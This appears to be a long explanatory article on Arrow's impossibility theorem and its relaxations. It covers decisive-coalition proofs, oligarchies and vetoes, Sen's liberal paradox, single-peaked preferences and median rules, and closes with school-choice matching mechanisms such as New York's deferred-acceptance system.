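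Scott and Antonsson's argument requires criteria to be comparable, so that someone can say how much extra cost a given gain in safety is worth. Jacobs and colleagues review results showing that comparability generally matters more than how fine the scale is. If criteria are comparable, even ordinal scores allow a satisfactory rule. But Jacobs and colleagues doubt that engineers can often compare all their criteria, since no saving makes up for a part that is too weak to work, and some people refuse to trade safety for anything.

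Jacobs and colleagues also give an example in which a team scores three designs on yield, safety, controllability and revenue. On a five-point scale from "inadequate" to "excellent", the first design beats the second by 14 points to 13. When the team only ranks the designs on each criterion, giving 3, 2 or 1 points, the second beats the first by 9 to 8. Jacobs and colleagues attribute this reversal to a violation of IIA. But the team had rated the first design excellent on safety and the second inadequate, and ranking them shrank that gap from four points to two. An engineer who trusts the size of the gaps on the five-point scale has good reason to prefer the first result, which is Scott and Antonsson's point.

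Franssen's argument requires that the method lack such comparisons and have to handle many possible profiles. The philosopher Susan Hurley, discussing moral criteria, raised a difficulty for the second premise. She pointed out that a criterion's ranking of fixed options can't change as a person's preferences can. Once the four designs are fixed, there is only one way to rank them by weight. Franssen could answer that engineers reuse a method on many projects. But Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed set of options, so a, b, c and d would have to become labels for different designs in each project. If each criterion ranked a labelled pair the same way in two projects, IIA would then require the method to do so too, even if the difference in cost was tiny in one and enormous in the other. That is hard to accept, for much the same reason as in Samuelson's chocolates example.

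So the theorem seriously constrains engineers who can only rank designs on each criterion and want one rule that works for every possible set of rankings. It constrains engineers much less if they can defend their trade-offs between criteria.

### Two typical mistakes

People sometimes cite the theorem against procedures it doesn't cover. In Stuart Pugh's controlled convergence method, a team compares each design with a reference design on every criterion, and Pugh's instructions forbid adding up the results. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the theorem can't be used against the method on this point, because the method has no rule for combining the criteria. Hazelrigg and the method's defenders have also argued over whether the team votes to settle each comparison. If it does, each vote compares one design with the same reference, so majority voting on a single criterion can't produce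 a cycle.

A method that escapes Arrow's theorem can still have other conflicts. Hazelrigg's *Not So Subtle Subtleties Regarding Preferences* (2014) describes an aeroplane that scores 7 out of 10 on each of ten attributes, for a total of 70. A rival scores 10 on nine attributes and 0 on safety, because it crashes almost every time it flies, and wins with 90. Treating the scores as comparable avoids Arrow's theorem, but adding them up still picks the wrong aeroplane.

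Dropping IIA doesn't remove every conflict between the remaining goals. Sen showed in 1970 that unrestricted domain and weak Pareto together conflict with giving each person the final say over even a small private sphere.

Hazelrigg recommends using mechanism design to align people's incentives instead of looking for group preferences. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem may still limit that approach.

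## Finding what each axiom contributes to the conflict

A designer who wants to weaken one of Arrow's axioms needs to know what that axiom does in the proof. The proof that shows this best starts with a rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and IIA. It then shows that the power to settle comparisons spreads from one pair of options to every pair and narrows from the whole group to one person. *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011), a set of lecture notes, gives a version based on Amartya Sen's work.

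### Decisive coalitions

A coalition is any set of people, from one person to the whole group. Coalition G is decisive for x over y if the collective preference puts x strictly above y whenever every member of G strictly prefers x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. G is decisive, without qualification, if it is decisive for every pair of alternatives in both directions. A dictator is the only member of a decisive coalition.

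The proof also uses a weaker notion, almost decisiveness. G is almost decisive for x over y if x ends up above y whenever everyone in G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) traces decisive coalitions to Arrow and the weaker notion to Sen. Under IIA, if x ends up above y in one profile with these preferences, it does so in every such profile, so a single profile is enough to establish that G is almost decisive for x over y.

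### From one pair to every pair

Suppose G is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be a third option. Take any profile in which everyone in G prefers x to z, while the others rank x and z in any order. Without changing anyone's order of x and z, we can rearrange the ballots so that members of G rank x first, y second and z third, and everyone else ranks y above both x and z. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule accepts these ballots.

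1. The collective preference puts x above y, because G is almost decisive and everyone else prefers y to x.
2. It puts y above z by weak Pareto, because everyone prefers y to z.
3. It puts x above z by transitivity.
4. By IIA, x was also above z at the original profile, where everyone had the same preferences between x and z.

So G is fully decisive for x over z. A similar argument replaces the first option instead of the second. If members of G rank z, x, y and everyone else puts x last, then the social ranking puts z above x by weak Pareto and x above y as before, so it puts z above y.

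Together, these two moves extend a coalition's power from one pair to every pair. On the committee of eleven, a coalition that is almost decisive for A over B is decisive for A over C, then for B over C, B over A, C over A and C over B, and finally for A over B itself. Arrow's axioms therefore prevent the committee from limiting a coalition's authority to one pair. If three members could settle A against B whenever they agreed, they could also settle every other pair whenever they agreed.

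### From everyone to one person

Weak Pareto makes the whole group decisive. The next step uses the committee's own profile to show that any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller decisive coalition. Suppose the nine members of the first two blocs are decisive. Five of them rank the options ABC and four rank them BCA, while the two outsiders rank them CAB. All nine prefer B to C, so the rule must rank B above C. Social ordering also requires the rule to compare A and C, which leaves two possibilities.

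- **A is above C.** Only the five ABC voters prefer A to C, and the other six prefer C to A. The five are therefore almost decisive for A over C, and by the previous step they are decisive.
- **C is above A or ties with it.** Since B is above C, transitivity puts B above A. Only the four BCA voters prefer B to A, so they are decisive.

The sizes of the blocs don't matter. One can divide any decisive coalition into two parts, give one part the ballot ABC and the other BCA, and give any outsiders CAB. One of the two parts must then be decisive. Starting from all eleven members, at most ten such divisions lead to a single decisive member, who is a dictator.

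Pairwise majority also ranks B above C and C above A, so transitivity would require it to rank B above A, although only four voters prefer B to A. Majority rule instead ranks A above B, as the other seven voters do, which completes the cycle.

| Assumption | Its role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Makes the rearranged ballots admissible |
| IIA | Extends a result at one profile to others with the same preferences over the pair |
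| Weak Pareto | Makes the whole group decisive and helps power spread between pairs |
| Social ordering | Spreads power through strict transitivity, and narrows it through completeness and transitivity with ties |
| Three or more options | Provides the third option that both steps need |
| Finitely many people | Ensures that the narrowing ends with one person |
| Non-dictatorship | Contradicts the conclusion |

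*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves that when no voter is indifferent, Arrow's other axioms prevent a rule from declaring a tie instead of siding with one part of a coalition. Suppose A and B tied. If A's supporters rank the options ACB and B's supporters rank them CBA, everyone prefers C to B, so C is above B and therefore above A. If instead A's supporters rank them ABC and B's supporters rank them BCA, everyone prefers B to C, so A is above C. But each voter has the same preference between A and C in both cases, so IIA requires the same result for A and C in both.

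In a group of two, this nearly proves Arrow's theorem by itself. If the two people disagree about A and B, one of them has to win, and that person is then almost decisive and so a dictator.

### Infinitely many people

The narrowing need not end if the group is infinite. Peter Fishburn in 1970, and Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann in 1972, showed that non-dictatorial rules can then satisfy all of Arrow's other axioms.

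In these rules, as in any rule that satisfies the other four axioms, the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. This means that the whole group is decisive, that either a coalition or its complement is decisive but never both, and that the overlap of two decisive coalitions is decisive. In a finite group, these properties imply that one person belongs to every decisive coalition. An infinite group also has "free" ultrafilters, in which there is no such person.

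This is little use to a designer, partly because real groups are finite. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, point out that nobody can define a free ultrafilter explicitly. Proofs that one exists rely on non-constructive methods such as the axiom of choice, so a designer could never write the rule down. Power would also be highly concentrated. If the infinite population were divided into any finite number of regions, even a million, exactly one region would be decisive, and its residents would get their way whenever they agreed. Kirman and Sondermann wrote of "invisible" dictators, although strictly speaking no individual is a dictator under these rules.

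Theorists still study the infinite case, partly because it can represent an endless succession of generations. Bossert and Suzumura note that restricting preferences is natural in that setting because time flows only one way.

### The dispute over collective rationality

In a finite group, a designer who keeps unrestricted domain and IIA must weaken social ordering or weak Pareto to avoid a dictator. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow should never have demanded collective rationality. Buchanan wrote that calling a group rational or irrational implies "the imputation to the group of an organic existence" apart from its members. Cato quotes this passage and considers it the most notable criticism of Arrow's basic postulates. On Buchanan's view, the committee's majority cycle shows only that its eleven members disagree.

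Arrow denied that collective rationality was "an illegitimate transfer from the individual to society". In the 1963 edition of his book, he defended transitivity by arguing that a group's choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it. This defense doesn't require the group to have a mind of its own, since members have good reason to care if whoever sets the order of votes can pick the winner, as the chair of the committee can under pairwise majority.

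Arrow left the idea undeveloped, and Charles Plott made it precise in 1973. Suppose a group divides a long list of options into smaller lists, chooses from each, and then chooses among the options that remain. The procedure is path independent if the final choice doesn't depend on the initial division. If C(S) is the set of options chosen from S, this means that, for any S and T,

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

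Pairwise majority fails this test at the committee's profile, where starting with {A, B} and {B, C} leads to A but starting with {A, C} and {B, C} leads to B.

Plott also found that path independence doesn't require a full social ordering. A complete collective preference is enough if its strict part is transitive, a property called quasi-transitivity. Ties need not be transitive, so A can tie with B and B with C even though A is above C. Arrow's defence therefore supports a weaker condition than the axiom he used. As a compromise, a designer can keep path independence and give up transitive ties.

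### Oligarchies

Sen showed in 1969 that quasi-transitivity is compatible with Arrow's other axioms, but conceded that the rule in the proof would not generally appeal to people. A simple rule of this kind ranks x above y if everyone prefers x to y, and otherwise treats them as tied. At the committee's profile, all three options tie, even though nine of the eleven members prefer B to C.

Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969, proved that all rules of this kind have a similar flaw. Each has an oligarchy, a unique set of people with two powers. If all the oligarchs prefer x to y, the collective preference ranks x above y. If even one of them does, the collective preference can't rank y above x, so when two oligarchs disagree about a pair, the result is a tie. Gibbard called such a rule a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any member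 of the old Polish parliament to block its business.

The proof of Arrow's theorem needs only a few changes to show why. The spreading step still works, because it uses only strict preferences. The narrowing step fails when C ties with A, because B can be above C without being above A. But the overlap of two decisive coalitions, G and H, is still decisive. Suppose that members of both rank the options ABC, those only in G rank them CAB, those only in H rank them BCA, and everyone else ranks them CBA. All of G prefers A to B and all of H prefers B to C, so society ranks A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Only the members of both coalitions prefer A to C, so they are almost decisive and hence decisive. If the overlap were empty, everyone would prefer C to A, and weak Pareto would put C above A, a contradiction.

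In a finite group, repeatedly taking the overlap of decisive coalitions leads to a smallest one that lies inside all the others, and its members are the oligarchs. Each oligarch has a veto. Suppose instead that an oligarch prefers A to B but B comes out above A. We can put C between A and B on that person's ballot and above both on everyone else's. Everyone now prefers C to B, so C is above B, which is above A. But only the oligarch prefers A to C, so the others are together a decisive coalition. That is impossible, since every decisive coalition includes every oligarch.

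The designer can choose the oligarchs, but no choice is attractive. With one oligarch, the rule is a dictatorship. If the oligarchs are one ABC voter and one BCA voter, B ranks above C and A ties with both, whatever the other nine members prefer. If the rule treats all members alike, everyone is an oligarch and a single dissenter can prevent a strict ranking of any pair.

John Weymark proved in 1984 that oligarchies also result if the collective preference must be transitive but may leave some pairs unranked (reported in Chakravarty, Mitra and Mutuswami's *Relaxing Arrow's Axioms*, 2023). Bossert and Suzumura found that transitivity and quasi-transitivity impose the same structure on decisive coalitions when completeness is not required.

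*Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* generalizes this link between rationality and power. It shows that, given unrestricted domain and IIA, consistency requirements on the collective preference correspond to requirements on which coalitions are decisive. It also provides an algorithm for translating many of these requirements, which complements other work on finding conflicts between axioms automatically.

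### Banning only cycles

A group can choose from any finite set of options as long as its strict preferences never form a cycle, because at least one option is then unbeaten. This property, acyclicity, is weaker than quasi-transitivity, and it allows better rules when there are few options and many voters.

Suppose the committee puts x above y only if at least eight of its eleven members prefer x to y, and otherwise declares a tie. This rule gives no member a veto and never produces a cycle among three options. A cycle through A, B and C would require eight votes for each of its three comparisons, or 24 in all, but each member's ranking can agree with at most two of the three, so the eleven members can supply at most 22. At the committee's profile, the rule puts B above C and leaves A tied with both, so A and B are unbeaten.

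This doesn't conflict with Livson and Prokopenko's theorem that relaxing transitivity alone leads to a cycle through all the options at some profile. Their definition of a cycle allows ties as long as at least one comparison is strict. For example, if B beats C, C ties with A, and A ties with B, the three options form a cycle in their sense, even though no option beats A or B.

The eight-vote rule still has drawbacks. It treats A's 7-to-4 lead over B as a tie, and its choices can depend on the order in which the committee compares the options. If five members rank the options ABC, three BCA and three CAB, then A beats B and B beats C, each by 8 to 3, and A ties with C. When the committee considers all three together, only A is unbeaten. If it first compares A with B and drops B, C remains, tied with A.

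The required majority must also grow with the number of options. With n voters and m options, a quota of q votes rules out cycles if q is greater than n(m − 1)/m. Eleven voters need a quota of eight for three options and ten for ten options. With eleven options they need unanimity, so every voter has a veto.

Several theorems give conditions under which someone must have some form of veto. The best-known is by Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein, from 1972. Ferejohn and Grether (1977), in *Some new impossibility theorems*, state its assumptions as follows:

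- The rule accepts every profile and always gives an acyclic collective preference.
- It satisfies the Pareto axiom and IIA.
- It satisfies May's condition of positive responsiveness for every pair, so one voter's move is enough to break a tie.

Some person then has a veto over every pair: if that person prefers x to y, the collective preference can't put y above x. The eight-vote rule avoids this because it isn't positively responsive. If x leads y by 6 to 5 and one voter switches to x, the pair is still tied. A designer who accepts a wide range of ties can therefore avoid this theorem.

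Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, replaced positive responsiveness with neutrality, which means the rule treats every pair of options alike, and monotonicity, which means extra support never harms an option. If there are at least as many options as people, any acyclic rule that meets both conditions gives somebody a veto. To see why, suppose nobody on the eleven-member committee has one. Then for each member, there is some profile at which the rule goes against that member's preference. By monotonicity and neutrality, the other ten can overrule that member on any pair when they agree. Now arrange eleven options in a circle and give each member a ballot that starts at a different point and goes round in the same direction. Ten members support each step round the circle, because only the member whose ballot ends there disagrees, so the rule produces a cycle.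 When voters may also be indifferent, Blau and Deb describe a hierarchy of vetoes that includes everyone.

Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, required only acyclicity, unrestricted domain, IIA and weak Pareto. They proved that if there are more options than people, someone can veto at least a minimum number of pairwise decisions, which depends on the numbers of options and people. This is weaker than a veto over every pair. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) does not need so many options because it considers vetoes held by groups.

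So the value of this relaxation depends on the problem. A large electorate with three candidates can rule out cycles with a quota just over two thirds. A small board choosing among dozens of possible budgets has to give some member a veto to rule out cycles, at least if its rule is neutral and monotonic. Relaxing ordering and IIA together makes further rules available.

Some theorists combine people's choices from each set of options instead of forming a collective preference. Kretz and Puppe found that this approach is still almost dictatorial if an option chosen from each of two sets must also be chosen from the two combined. Without this consistency condition, certain quota rules become possible.

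### Doing without weak Pareto

Weak Pareto appears twice in the proof, but replacing it with a much weaker condition removes little of the conflict. In 1972 Robert Wilson kept unrestricted domain, social ordering and IIA, and replaced weak Pareto with non-imposition. Non-imposition requires that no option rank strictly above another at every profile of individual preferences.

With at least three options and finitely many people, Wilson's conditions leave only three possibilities:

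- The rule has a dictator.
- The rule has a reverse dictator, whose strict preferences the collective preference always turns round.
- The rule is null, meaning that it declares every option tied at every profile.

*A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition* (Tanaka, 2003) considers the stricter condition that every option must be able to rank strictly above every other. The null rule fails this condition, so only a dictator or reverse dictator remains. Chakravarty and colleagues call null and reverse-dictatorial rules "quite uninteresting", and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing them.

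Some people have regarded Wilson's theorem as more fundamental than Arrow's, because Arrow's follows from it when weak Pareto is added. *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle* argues that the two are essentially the same result. Apart from the null rule, a rule that satisfies Wilson's conditions either always follows unanimous strict preferences or always reverses them. If it follows them, it has a dictator by Arrow's theorem. If it reverses them, reversing its rankings gives a rule that satisfies Arrow's first four axioms and so has a dictator, who is a reverse dictator under the original rule.

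A designer who also gives up non-imposition has more freedom. Suppose the committee always puts A first, perhaps because A honours an existing contract, and ranks B and C by majority vote. This rule always produces an ordering, satisfies IIA, and has no dictator. It violates weak Pareto because A stays on top even if all eleven members prefer B. Fixed priorities like this can be sensible, but they avoid the conflict by removing comparisons from the vote. If the committee had three options to rank below A and fixed nothing about their order, Wilson's theorem would apply to those three.

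### Pareto and personal rights

Sen's 1970 result on personal rights gives another reason to question weak Pareto. Arrow's axioms already rule out such rights, because anyone who is decisive over one private matter is decisive over everything. Sen showed that dropping IIA and transitivity doesn't solve this problem. A rule that accepts every profile and satisfies weak Pareto will produce a cycle at some profile if it gives even two people the final say over one pair of options each.

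Sen's example involves two people, one prudish and one lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would most like the prude to have to read it.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it |
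| Lewd person | The prude reads it | The lewd person reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the prude and the lewd person each have the final say over their own reading, "nobody" ranks above "the prude", and "the lewd person" ranks above "nobody". But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it, so weak Pareto puts "the prude" above "the lewd person". The three comparisons form a cycle. A rule that only picks winners faces the same conflict. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* states a version for such rules. If each person can keep one or the other of two options from winning, the rule cannot satisfy the Pareto condition when there are more than two options.

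Those who would relax weak Pareto can point out that the unanimity here rests on each person's interest in what the other reads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen argued that weak Pareto can be morally too demanding because it makes unanimous preferences override everything else that might matter, including rights. A designer could follow unanimous preferences except when they concern somebody's private life.

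Gibbard suggested keeping weak Pareto and allowing people to waive their rights. If the prude insists on not reading the book, the lewd person will read it, which is the prude's worst outcome. The prude would do better to waive the right and read it. This solution is attractive if the prude can foresee what the lewd person will do and is free to keep the right, but less so if a rule waives the right automatically, since the prude may value having the choice.

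Relaxing weak Pareto to protect rights doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem as long as social ordering, IIA and non-imposition remain. Wilson's theorem still applies, and none of the rules it allows gives two people a private sphere. In Sen's example, the conflict would also disappear if each person cared only about their own reading, but a designer can't assume that under unrestricted domain.

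## Limiting the preferences the rule must handle

Arrow himself chose to relax unrestricted domain. If a designer has good reason to expect that some rankings won't occur, the other four axioms may become compatible. This works best when the options lie along a line, as tax rates and thermostat settings do.

### Single-peaked preferences

Suppose the options are ordered from left to right. A voter's ranking is single-peaked on that line if the voter has one favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. That is, the voter prefers b to a whenever b lies between a and the voter's favourite. Someone whose favourite tax rate is 20% might put either 10% or 40% second, but wouldn't put 70% above 40%. A profile is single-peaked if every voter's ranking is single-peaked on the same line.

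Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give an equivalent test: of any three options, no voter ranks last the one that lies between the other two on the line. So only the two options at the ends of the line can come last on a ballot. The restriction is mild with three options, where a given line allows four of the six strict rankings, but with ten options it allows only 512 of about 3.6 million.

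The committee of eleven fails the test. Five members rank C last, four rank A last and two rank B last, so no option can go in the middle. Suppose the two CAB voters ranked the options CBA instead. Nobody would rank B last, and the line A-B-C would fit all eleven members. B would beat A by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2, while C would still beat A by 6 to 5, so the majority ranking would be BCA and there would be no cycle. B would also be the median choice, because if the members lined up by favourite, with five at A, four at B and two at C, the sixth member would be at B.

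The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority always gives a transitive ranking with the median voter's favourite on top. The proof is short if no voter is indifferent between two options.

Let c be the median favourite and a any option to its left. The median voter prefers c to a, and so does everyone whose favourite lies further right. Together they form a majority, so c beats a, and the same argument covers the options to the right of c. To rule out cycles, suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, labelled so that y lies between the other two on the line. At least one voter must belong to both the majority that prefers z to x and the majority that prefers x to y. That voter ranks y last, which contradicts the test.

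So on this domain, pairwise majority satisfies all of Arrow's other axioms. His proof does not apply here because its narrowing step uses a profile containing the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, and no arrangement of A, B and C along a line allows all three.

When the number of voters is even, ties can prevent pairwise majority from producing an ordering. If two voters hold BAC and two hold CBA, A ties with C and C ties with B, yet all four prefer B to A. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, describe a family of rules that avoids this. The designer writes n − 1 single-peaked "phantom" ballots in advance and applies pairwise majority to them together with the n real ones. The total, 2n − 1, is always odd, so Black's theorem guarantees an ordering. The rule treats all voters alike. It satisfies IIA because it compares options in pairs, and weak Pareto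 because the real voters outnumber the phantoms.

### Median rules

A group that needs only a winner can choose the median of its members' favourites. This rule is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. A voter whose favourite lies to the left of the median cannot gain by misreporting it. Reporting another favourite to the left of the median leaves the median where it is, and reporting one to the right either changes nothing or moves the median further right, which the voter likes less. The same reasoning applies in reverse to voters on the right, and a voter whose favourite is the median has nothing to gain.

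In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules share this property. When everyone knows the line in advance, a rule is anonymous, Pareto optimal and strategy-proof exactly when it picks

median(t₁, …, tₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

where t₁ to tₙ are the voters' favourites and α₁ to αₙ₋₁ are phantom favourites that the designer has fixed. If the designer gives up Pareto optimality but still uses only the voters' favourites, there are n + 1 phantoms.

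A designer can place the phantoms to favour one end of the line. In the amended committee, with CBA in place of CAB, five phantoms at A and five at C cancel out, and B wins. With seven at A and three at C, A wins unless at least eight of the eleven members have a favourite to its right. Only six do, so A wins. That might suit a committee for which A is the status quo. On a numerical scale, evenly spaced phantoms give roughly the average of the favourites, but members have no incentive to exaggerate, as they would if the rule took the average itself.

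Moulin's result depends on fixing the line beforehand. As Elkind and colleagues point out, if the designer infers the line from the ballots, a dishonest ballot might change it. The voters' preferences also have to fit the line, and ballots that list only favourites can't show whether they do. In the committee's original profile, the median on the line A-B-C is B, which the two CAB voters like least. If one of them claims to favour A, six of the eleven reports are at A and A wins.

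Some simple restrictions on preferences do not lead to a median rule. If a town must site a landfill along a road, each resident may have one worst location and prefer sites further from it in either direction. These single-dipped preferences are single-peaked preferences turned upside down, so pairwise majority still has no cycles when the number of voters is odd. But Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, recall an earlier result that a strategy-proof rule which respects unanimity can then choose only between the two ends of the road. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) cites a related finding by Chatterji and Zeng that strategy-proof rules depend only on voters' favourites, as median rules do, essentially if and only if preferences are single-peaked.

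### Testing the assumption

With three options, a designer can place each one in the middle in turn and count the voters who rank it last. The smallest count is the minimum number of voters the designer would have to remove to make the profile single-peaked. For the committee, that number is two, with B in the middle.

For longer lists, Elkind and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable line or shows that there is none, in time proportional to the size of the ballots. Finding the smallest number of voters to remove is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A fast approximation never removes more than twice as many as necessary. With four options, a designer can skip both algorithms and try all twelve lines.

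Exact single-peakedness is rare in practice. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2017 report by Mattei and Walsh that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contained no single-peaked profile of complete strict rankings. This is unsurprising for large electorates, where one unusual ballot can break the pattern. Cycles may still be rare, because single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary to prevent them.

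It is more useful to ask how close a profile comes to being single-peaked. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) measured this by the largest share of people whose rankings are single-peaked along the same ordering of the options. If no ranking contains ties, the share can't fall below 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four or 2/15 with five. They also generated a million random profiles of three options and found that a higher share made a majority winner more likely.

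Their main data came from nine deliberative polls on thirteen issues. In each poll, a random sample of the public answers questions, receives balanced briefing material, spends a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answers the same questions again. The share rose by 0.101 on average, but the effect depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

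| Public attention | Issues | Options per issue | Mean share before | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 4 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 or 5 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came in New Haven, on whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue. The options on that question have a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share fell from 0.828 to 0.776 on whether Australia should become a republic, which the public had already debated at length.

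Agreement on first choices rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average, so people didn't simply come to want the same thing. List and colleagues suggest that discussion helps people agree on what they are disagreeing about. In support, they found that the share rose by 0.147 among participants who knew most about the issue afterwards and by 0.052 among the rest. In an experiment within the New Haven poll, groups discussed the two topics in different orders, and most of the rise on revenue sharing came while each group was discussing it.

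This is good evidence that discussion can bring rankings closer to a line, at least on unfamiliar issues. It is weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles, because all thirteen issues already had a majority winner before anyone met. A high share of rankings that fit a line also doesn't guarantee a majority winner. The committee has a cycle even though nine of its eleven members fit the line A-B-C, a share of 0.82, which is higher than any of the thirteen issues reached after discussion.

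### More than one dimension

Many choices involve several dimensions, such as how much to tax and how strictly to regulate. Single-peakedness then restricts preferences much less. Under one common definition, a voter whose favourite is a is required to prefer b to c only when b lies between a and c on every dimension.

This allows the committee's cycle. Suppose the options run A-B-C on one dimension and B-A-C on the other. B is in the middle on the first and A is in the middle on the second, so no option lies between the other two on both. Voters may therefore rank the three in any order. Elkind and colleagues prove that two dimensions can accommodate every profile of up to four options, and three dimensions every profile of up to sixteen. But they report that in real election data, the best pair of dimensions they found fitted only 47% to 65% of voters.

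Strategy-proof rules do somewhat better. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) studies groups that must choose two numbers at once, such as the start and end of an event. Each person has a favourite interval and prefers any change that moves the start, the end or both closer to it without overshooting. The group can take the median start and the median end. If three people want 9:00 to 12:00, 10:00 to 17:00 and 14:00 to 16:00, the event runs from 10:00 to 16:00.

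Yu proves that, when the number of people is odd, this is the only strategy-proof rule that is efficient and treats everyone alike. No such rule exists when the number is even. For more than two dimensions, Yu cites a 2007 result by Nehring and Puppe that strategy-proof and efficient rules are almost dictatorial for a broad class of problems.

### Economic preferences

Economists often assume that people want more of every good, or that they care only about their own share. These assumptions rule out a vast number of individual rankings, but Le Breton and Weymark found in a survey of the research that some version of Arrow's theorem typically still holds for the kinds of preferences that interest economists, apart from single-peaked preferences on a line.

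The reason is that a few unrestricted comparisons are enough to produce the impossibility. A free triple is a set of three options that each person might rank in any order. Suppose a city is choosing between three combinations of parks and buses: (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). All residents want more of both services, but that doesn't rank these combinations, because none has at least as much of both as another. Someone who values balance may put (2, 2) first, while someone who cares about the total will put it last.

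Arrow's theorem applies to each free triple separately, so any rule that produces an ordering and satisfies IIA and weak Pareto has a dictator on each one. Two free triples that share a pair of options must have the same dictator, since two people who disagreed about that pair couldn't both get their way. The same person is therefore the dictator on every triple in a chain where each triple shares a pair with the next.

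In 1979 Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite generalized this argument to groups whose members all have the same set of possible preferences. Their theorem applies if there are at least two pairs on which preferences can vary and such chains link all of them. Everyone agrees about the remaining pairs, so by weak Pareto the group's ranking matches the dictator's there too. The theorem does not apply to single-peaked preferences on a line, which have no free triples because nobody can rank the middle of three options last.

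A designer should therefore ask whether a restriction leaves any free triples and whether they overlap, which matters much more than how many rankings the restriction excludes. It sometimes helps to require only a choice from the feasible options instead of a full ranking. Le Breton and Weymark report that Arrow's conditions are then compatible for some economic preferences but not for others. Payments offer another way to avoid the impossibility if the designer can make assumptions about how people value money.

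### Assigning places

Restricting preferences helps more when a group has to give each person one place, such as a seat at a school. If pupils care only about their own school, each is indifferent between any two assignments that send her to the same one, wherever everyone else goes. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then doesn't apply, because its proof relies on people being able to rank the outcomes in any order.

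The simplest strategy-proof mechanism lets pupils choose in turn from the remaining places, perhaps in an order drawn by lot. The first pupil is technically a dictator, since she always gets one of her favourite outcomes, but she has little say over where anyone else goes. Other mechanisms have no dictator even in this sense. In top trading cycles, pupils effectively start with the places for which they have priority and swap them until no further swap would help. This mechanism is strategy-proof. It is also efficient, meaning no other assignment would make some pupils better off without making others worse off.

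When schools have preferences or priorities of their own, a designer may have to choose between an assignment that is stable and one that is efficient for pupils. An assignment is stable if no pupil would rather attend a different school that has a free seat for her or has admitted somebody it ranks below her.

New York City faced this choice in 2003, when it redesigned the system that matched more than 90,000 pupils a year to high schools. Under the old system some schools hid places so that they could fill them later with pupils they preferred, and some favoured applicants who ranked them first or second. Families had to guess which schools were worth listing. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, describe the replacement, which they helped to design. It uses an algorithm called deferred acceptance:

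1. Each pupil applies to her first choice.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and schools compare them with the pupils they are holding.
4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

The result is stable. Ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy for pupils, because an unsuccessful application to a popular school doesn't hurt their chances elsewhere. No stable mechanism is strategy-proof for the schools as well. New York limits lists to twelve schools, so the guarantee for pupils is only approximate. However, between 72% and 80% of applicants list fewer than twelve.

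Many schools rank large groups of pupils equally, so the city also had to decide how to break ties. Officials thought it fairer to draw a separate lottery number for each pupil at each school. The economists recommended one number per pupil, and simulations with real applications persuaded the city. In the 2006–07 data, about 32,100 pupils got their first choice with a single number, compared with 29,850 with separate numbers, but almost 200 more pupils went without a place.

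Breaking ties by lottery can waste opportunities. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give an example with three pupils and three schools, X, Y and Z, that have one seat each.

| Pupil | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | X | Z |
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | X | Y | Z |

School Y ranks the pupils 2, 1, 3, and School Z ranks them 3, 1, 2. School X has no preference, so the lottery orders them 1, 3, 2. Deferred acceptance sends pupil 1 to X, pupil 2 to Y and pupil 3 to Z. Pupils 1 and 2 would each get their first choice if they swapped. Pupil 3 ranks above pupil 2 at X only because of the lottery, so the swap would violate no real priority.

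But a mechanism that made such swaps would reward lying. Suppose pupil 1 actually prefers Z to X. If everyone reports honestly, deferred acceptance sends her to Z, pupil 2 to Y and pupil 3 to X, and no swap can help one pupil without hurting another. If pupil 1 pretends to prefer X to Z, the reports match the table, and the swap gets her into Y, her favourite. The paper's main theorem generalises this example. If a strategy-proof mechanism, stable or not, ever makes some pupils better off than deferred acceptance does, it must make others worse off at some profile.

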